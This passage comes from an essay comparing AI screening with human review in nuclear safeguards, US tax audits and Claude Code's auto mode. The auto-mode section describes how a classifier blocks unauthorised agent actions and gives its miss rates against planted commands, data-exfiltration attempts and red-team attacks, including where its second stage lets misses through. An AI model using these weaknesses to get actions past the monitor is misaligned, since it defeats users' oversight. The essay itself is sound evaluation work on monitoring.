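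The IAEA has a similar system. Thomas and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise casks moving from ponds to dry storage at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design whose footage is especially burdensome to review. In tests, the networks were far more accurate than motion detection. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes review software, tested by both the IAEA and Euratom, that shows the networks' detections as flags. The system can also fill in part of the inspector's report, which saves time but may encourage inspectors to defer to it.

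According to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a January 2025 workshop, AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This rule protects operators from being accused on the basis of software output alone, but it does little about relevant events that the screener misses. Removing 689 events from the queue amounts to concluding, without human review, that nothing relevant happened in them. The report also recommends quality control of AI outputs for as long as a system is in use. Having people review a random sample of the discarded events would be one form of quality control.

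A classifier trained on known activities may also fail on an activity that nobody foresaw. The workshop report suggests exploring more general models that could detect unexpected movements. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a toolkit built on such models at a training exercise, but the demonstration did not measure what the toolkit misses.

### Tax audits in the United States

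The IRS has to detect underreported tax, the largest part of the gap between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports the IRS's estimate that this tax gap was $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of all federal tax owed.

Random audits under the National Research Program measure this gap and provide training data for one of the main scoring models. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* explains that the IRS avoids the selective labels problem by not training that model on the results of targeted audits. In a random audit, examiners check a return almost line by line, whereas a targeted audit covers a few issues.

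For tax year 2014, the IRS audited about one return in 10,000 at random. The sample then fell from 14,200 returns for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, which the agency attributed to declining resources. It reached 1,500 for 2020 and recovered to 4,000 for 2021. By then the IRS was using AI models to choose the sample, in two parts:

- **1,500 returns from the whole population.** The IRS groups returns partly by how much an audit might reveal about new kinds of noncompliance, then draws at random within each group. Every return has a chance of selection.
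- **2,500 high-risk returns.** The IRS picks these from the remainder because the models predict a large change in tax.

Only the 1,500 returns can support an estimate for all taxpayers without further assumptions. They are about one return in 100,000. At that rate, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 times the gain to deter anyone, so deterrence has to come from targeted audits and from the income reports that employers and others send to the IRS. GAO notes that taxpayers report income more accurately when a third party also reports it.

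The smaller sample also makes estimates for particular groups less precise. The random audits used to include more than 2,500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, but now include fewer than 500. For an error rate near 25%, that change would widen the 95% margin of error of a simple random sample from about 1.7 percentage points to 3.8. Federal guidelines in 2018 called for a margin of 3 points or less, although later ones are more flexible.

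Even a thorough audit can miss a lot. The IRS adjusts for differences in examiners' skill and experience, which raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. If the adjustment is right, examiners found only about 52% of the underreported tax on the returns they audited. The IRS had not analysed the reasons for the difference, so GAO could not tell how much came from examiners' mistakes and how much from the statistical method. In July 2025, the IRS was developing a new method with an outside group.

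*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* examines whether one set of audits can both recover money and measure noncompliance. Its method, adaptive bin sampling, can first select some of the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It then groups returns by predicted risk, gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection, and draws at random within each group. Because each return's chance of selection is known, inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate of noncompliance. One setting controls how strongly the draw favours risky returns, and another sets a minimum chance of selection for each group.

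The researchers simulated 600 audits a year using the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. The table compares three ways of selecting returns. Bias is the average error in the estimate of underreporting, and spread is the estimate's standard deviation across repeated simulations.

| Selection | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits with almost no change in tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
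| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling recovered only 5% less than always choosing the highest prediction, a difference within the margin of error. But its estimates varied so much that a single estimate would typically be off by 31%, compared with about 19% for the biased method. The argument for the unbiased estimate is that its errors average out over several years and the agency can calculate their likely size. Without random audits, nobody would know that the biased estimate was 16% off. The simulation used returns that taxpayers had already filed, so it cannot show how they would respond to the new selection rule.

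Random audits can also show that a screener is selecting for the wrong thing. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods and could only calculate a range. Much of the disparity was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit.

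Because targeted audits cover only selected returns, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 random audits to simulate other selection rules. A rule that targeted overclaimed credits, as the main audit program for these claimants does, selected Black claimants more often than others, while one that targeted the largest total underpayment selected them less often. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black.

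A screener can therefore catch most of the violations its designers chose to target and still miss larger ones. Auditors could find more unpaid tax if the target changed, but auditing business income costs more than sending letters that ask for proof that a child lives with the claimant.

The IRS keeps most of its selection criteria confidential so that taxpayers cannot manipulate their risk of audit. The government has disclosed some inputs, such as child custody records, and has said that race is not an input. After an audit, a taxpayer may owe more tax and a penalty, and can appeal. Many credit claimants bear a burden sooner, because about two-thirds of their audits delay the refund until the audit ends.

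Since 2025, the shortage of reviewers has become much worse. The agency's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Treasury watchdog figures reported by CFO Brew. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, new audits of individuals fell 30% and audit revenue fell 35%, from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion. Audits of partnerships fell 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026).

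The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that technology was helping it target audits more efficiently. The revenue figures do not show such a gain, although they also include audits of companies and audits that began before the cuts. An evaluation of the models that select high-income returns could settle the matter, but GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) still lists it as unfinished. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some.

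The new random sample has a similar gap. The IRS dropped its traditional sampling method after tax year 2019, before it had evaluated the replacement. By August 2025 it had documented how the AI models work but had not finished its evaluation plan, and work on a process for validating the models had been on hold since at least May, according to GAO.

### Automatic approval of coding agents' actions

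In Claude Code's auto mode, the subject is the coding agent, and a violation is a dangerous action the user did not authorise. The agent can read files and edit files inside its project without screening, because reading changes nothing and users can check the edits later. A classifier judges most other actions before they run. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans for individuals and small teams.

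A flag here normally blocks the action instead of sending it to human review. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person steps in only after repeated blocks. If no person is available, the program stops. The agent loses little from a block beyond the failed attempt, so L in the deterrence condition is close to zero. The scheme therefore cannot rely on deterrence and has to stop each dangerous action before it happens.

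Anthropic publishes the default rules because users need to know what their agent may do, and customers can change them. The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to make an action look harmless.

The false alarm rate on real actions is 0.4%, and the published miss rates vary with the source of the dangerous actions.

| Source of the dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
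|---|---|---|
| Real sessions in which someone noticed a problem | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Not published | 7% |

None of these is a random sample of the actions that the classifier allowed. The 52 real cases come closest to normal use, but they include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. The classifier's miss rate on dangerous actions that nobody noticed could be higher or lower. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% from an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the mix of cases.

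The Apollo result is the best evidence about adaptation. Anthropic improved the classifier using attacks that Apollo had shared, and Apollo then tried others it had withheld. The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but Apollo did not design new attacks against the improved version.

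In a separate outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with malicious instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because fewer than 0.1% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models even without it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures exclude any harm in unflagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from differences between the users who chose each one. Anthropic's accounts describe no random human review of unflagged sessions, though it may do some without publishing the results.

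The evidence for automating routine approvals is stronger than the evidence that the classifier misses little. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is some evidence that people reviewing agents' actions get worse as their workload grows.

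Customers keep human review for the actions they worry about most. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at another company does not let the agent message people without approval. Anthropic also recommends manual review of high-stakes changes. This means reviewing 100% of actions in the stratum where a miss would do the most harm.

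Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, and Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. To judge the classifier, Gusto would need to know how many blocks were correct and what happened in the other 90% of sessions.

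### What each could adopt from the others

The table gives short answers to the five questions.

| Question | Euratom cameras | US tax audits | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must it detect? | Diversion of nuclear material | Underreported tax | Dangerous actions without the user's authorisation |
| Who knows the rule? | General design is public | Some inputs are public, most criteria are confidential | Default rules are public |
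| Random human review of unflagged cases? | None mentioned in the announcement | About one return in 100,000 for tax year 2021 | None mentioned in Anthropic's accounts |
| How does the overseer measure misses? | Validation with inspectors, no miss rate in the announcement | Random audits, adjusted for examiners' misses | Tests on noticed, planted and synthetic cases |
| What follows detection? | An inspector interprets the event | More tax, possibly a penalty, and a right to appeal | A block, then a human after repeated blocks |

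Euratom could adopt the IRS's random review and publish the results without revealing anything about particular plants. It could also use planted cases, as Anthropic does. Inspectors could withhold some footage of real fuel movements from the tool's training data and later insert it into the stream from the same camera. If they also gave the footage to a colleague who reviewed events by hand, they could compare the tool's miss rate with a human's. People who watch hours of empty footage presumably miss events too, so a tool that misses some could still be an improvement.

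The IRS could follow Euratom in testing a new model at length with its users before relying on it. The IRS ran its old and new sampling methods side by side for only one tax year. It could also adopt a direct test of reviewers from Anthropic. Several examiners would work independently on the same prepared file, which would contain known errors, and the IRS would count how many each one found. The results would help show whether the statistical adjustment for missed tax is reasonable, although the test would not reproduce a full audit, in which examiners question a taxpayer and request records.

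Anthropic could randomly review actions from accounts that have agreed to share their data, to find dangerous ones that nobody noticed at the time. Dangerous actions may be very rare, so the company would do best to sample some kinds of allowed action more heavily, as the IRS does with returns that might reveal new kinds of noncompliance.

Anthropic's own figures suggest starting human review with the actions that the classifier's first stage flags and its second stage clears. These make up roughly 8% of actions but about 60% of the misses, because the second stage clears some dangerous actions and so raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. A random review in this group would be perhaps 18 times as likely to find a miss as one among the other allowed actions. The estimate is rough because it rests on 52 cases, and some random reviews should still go to the other actions, where misses pass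 without a flag from either stage.
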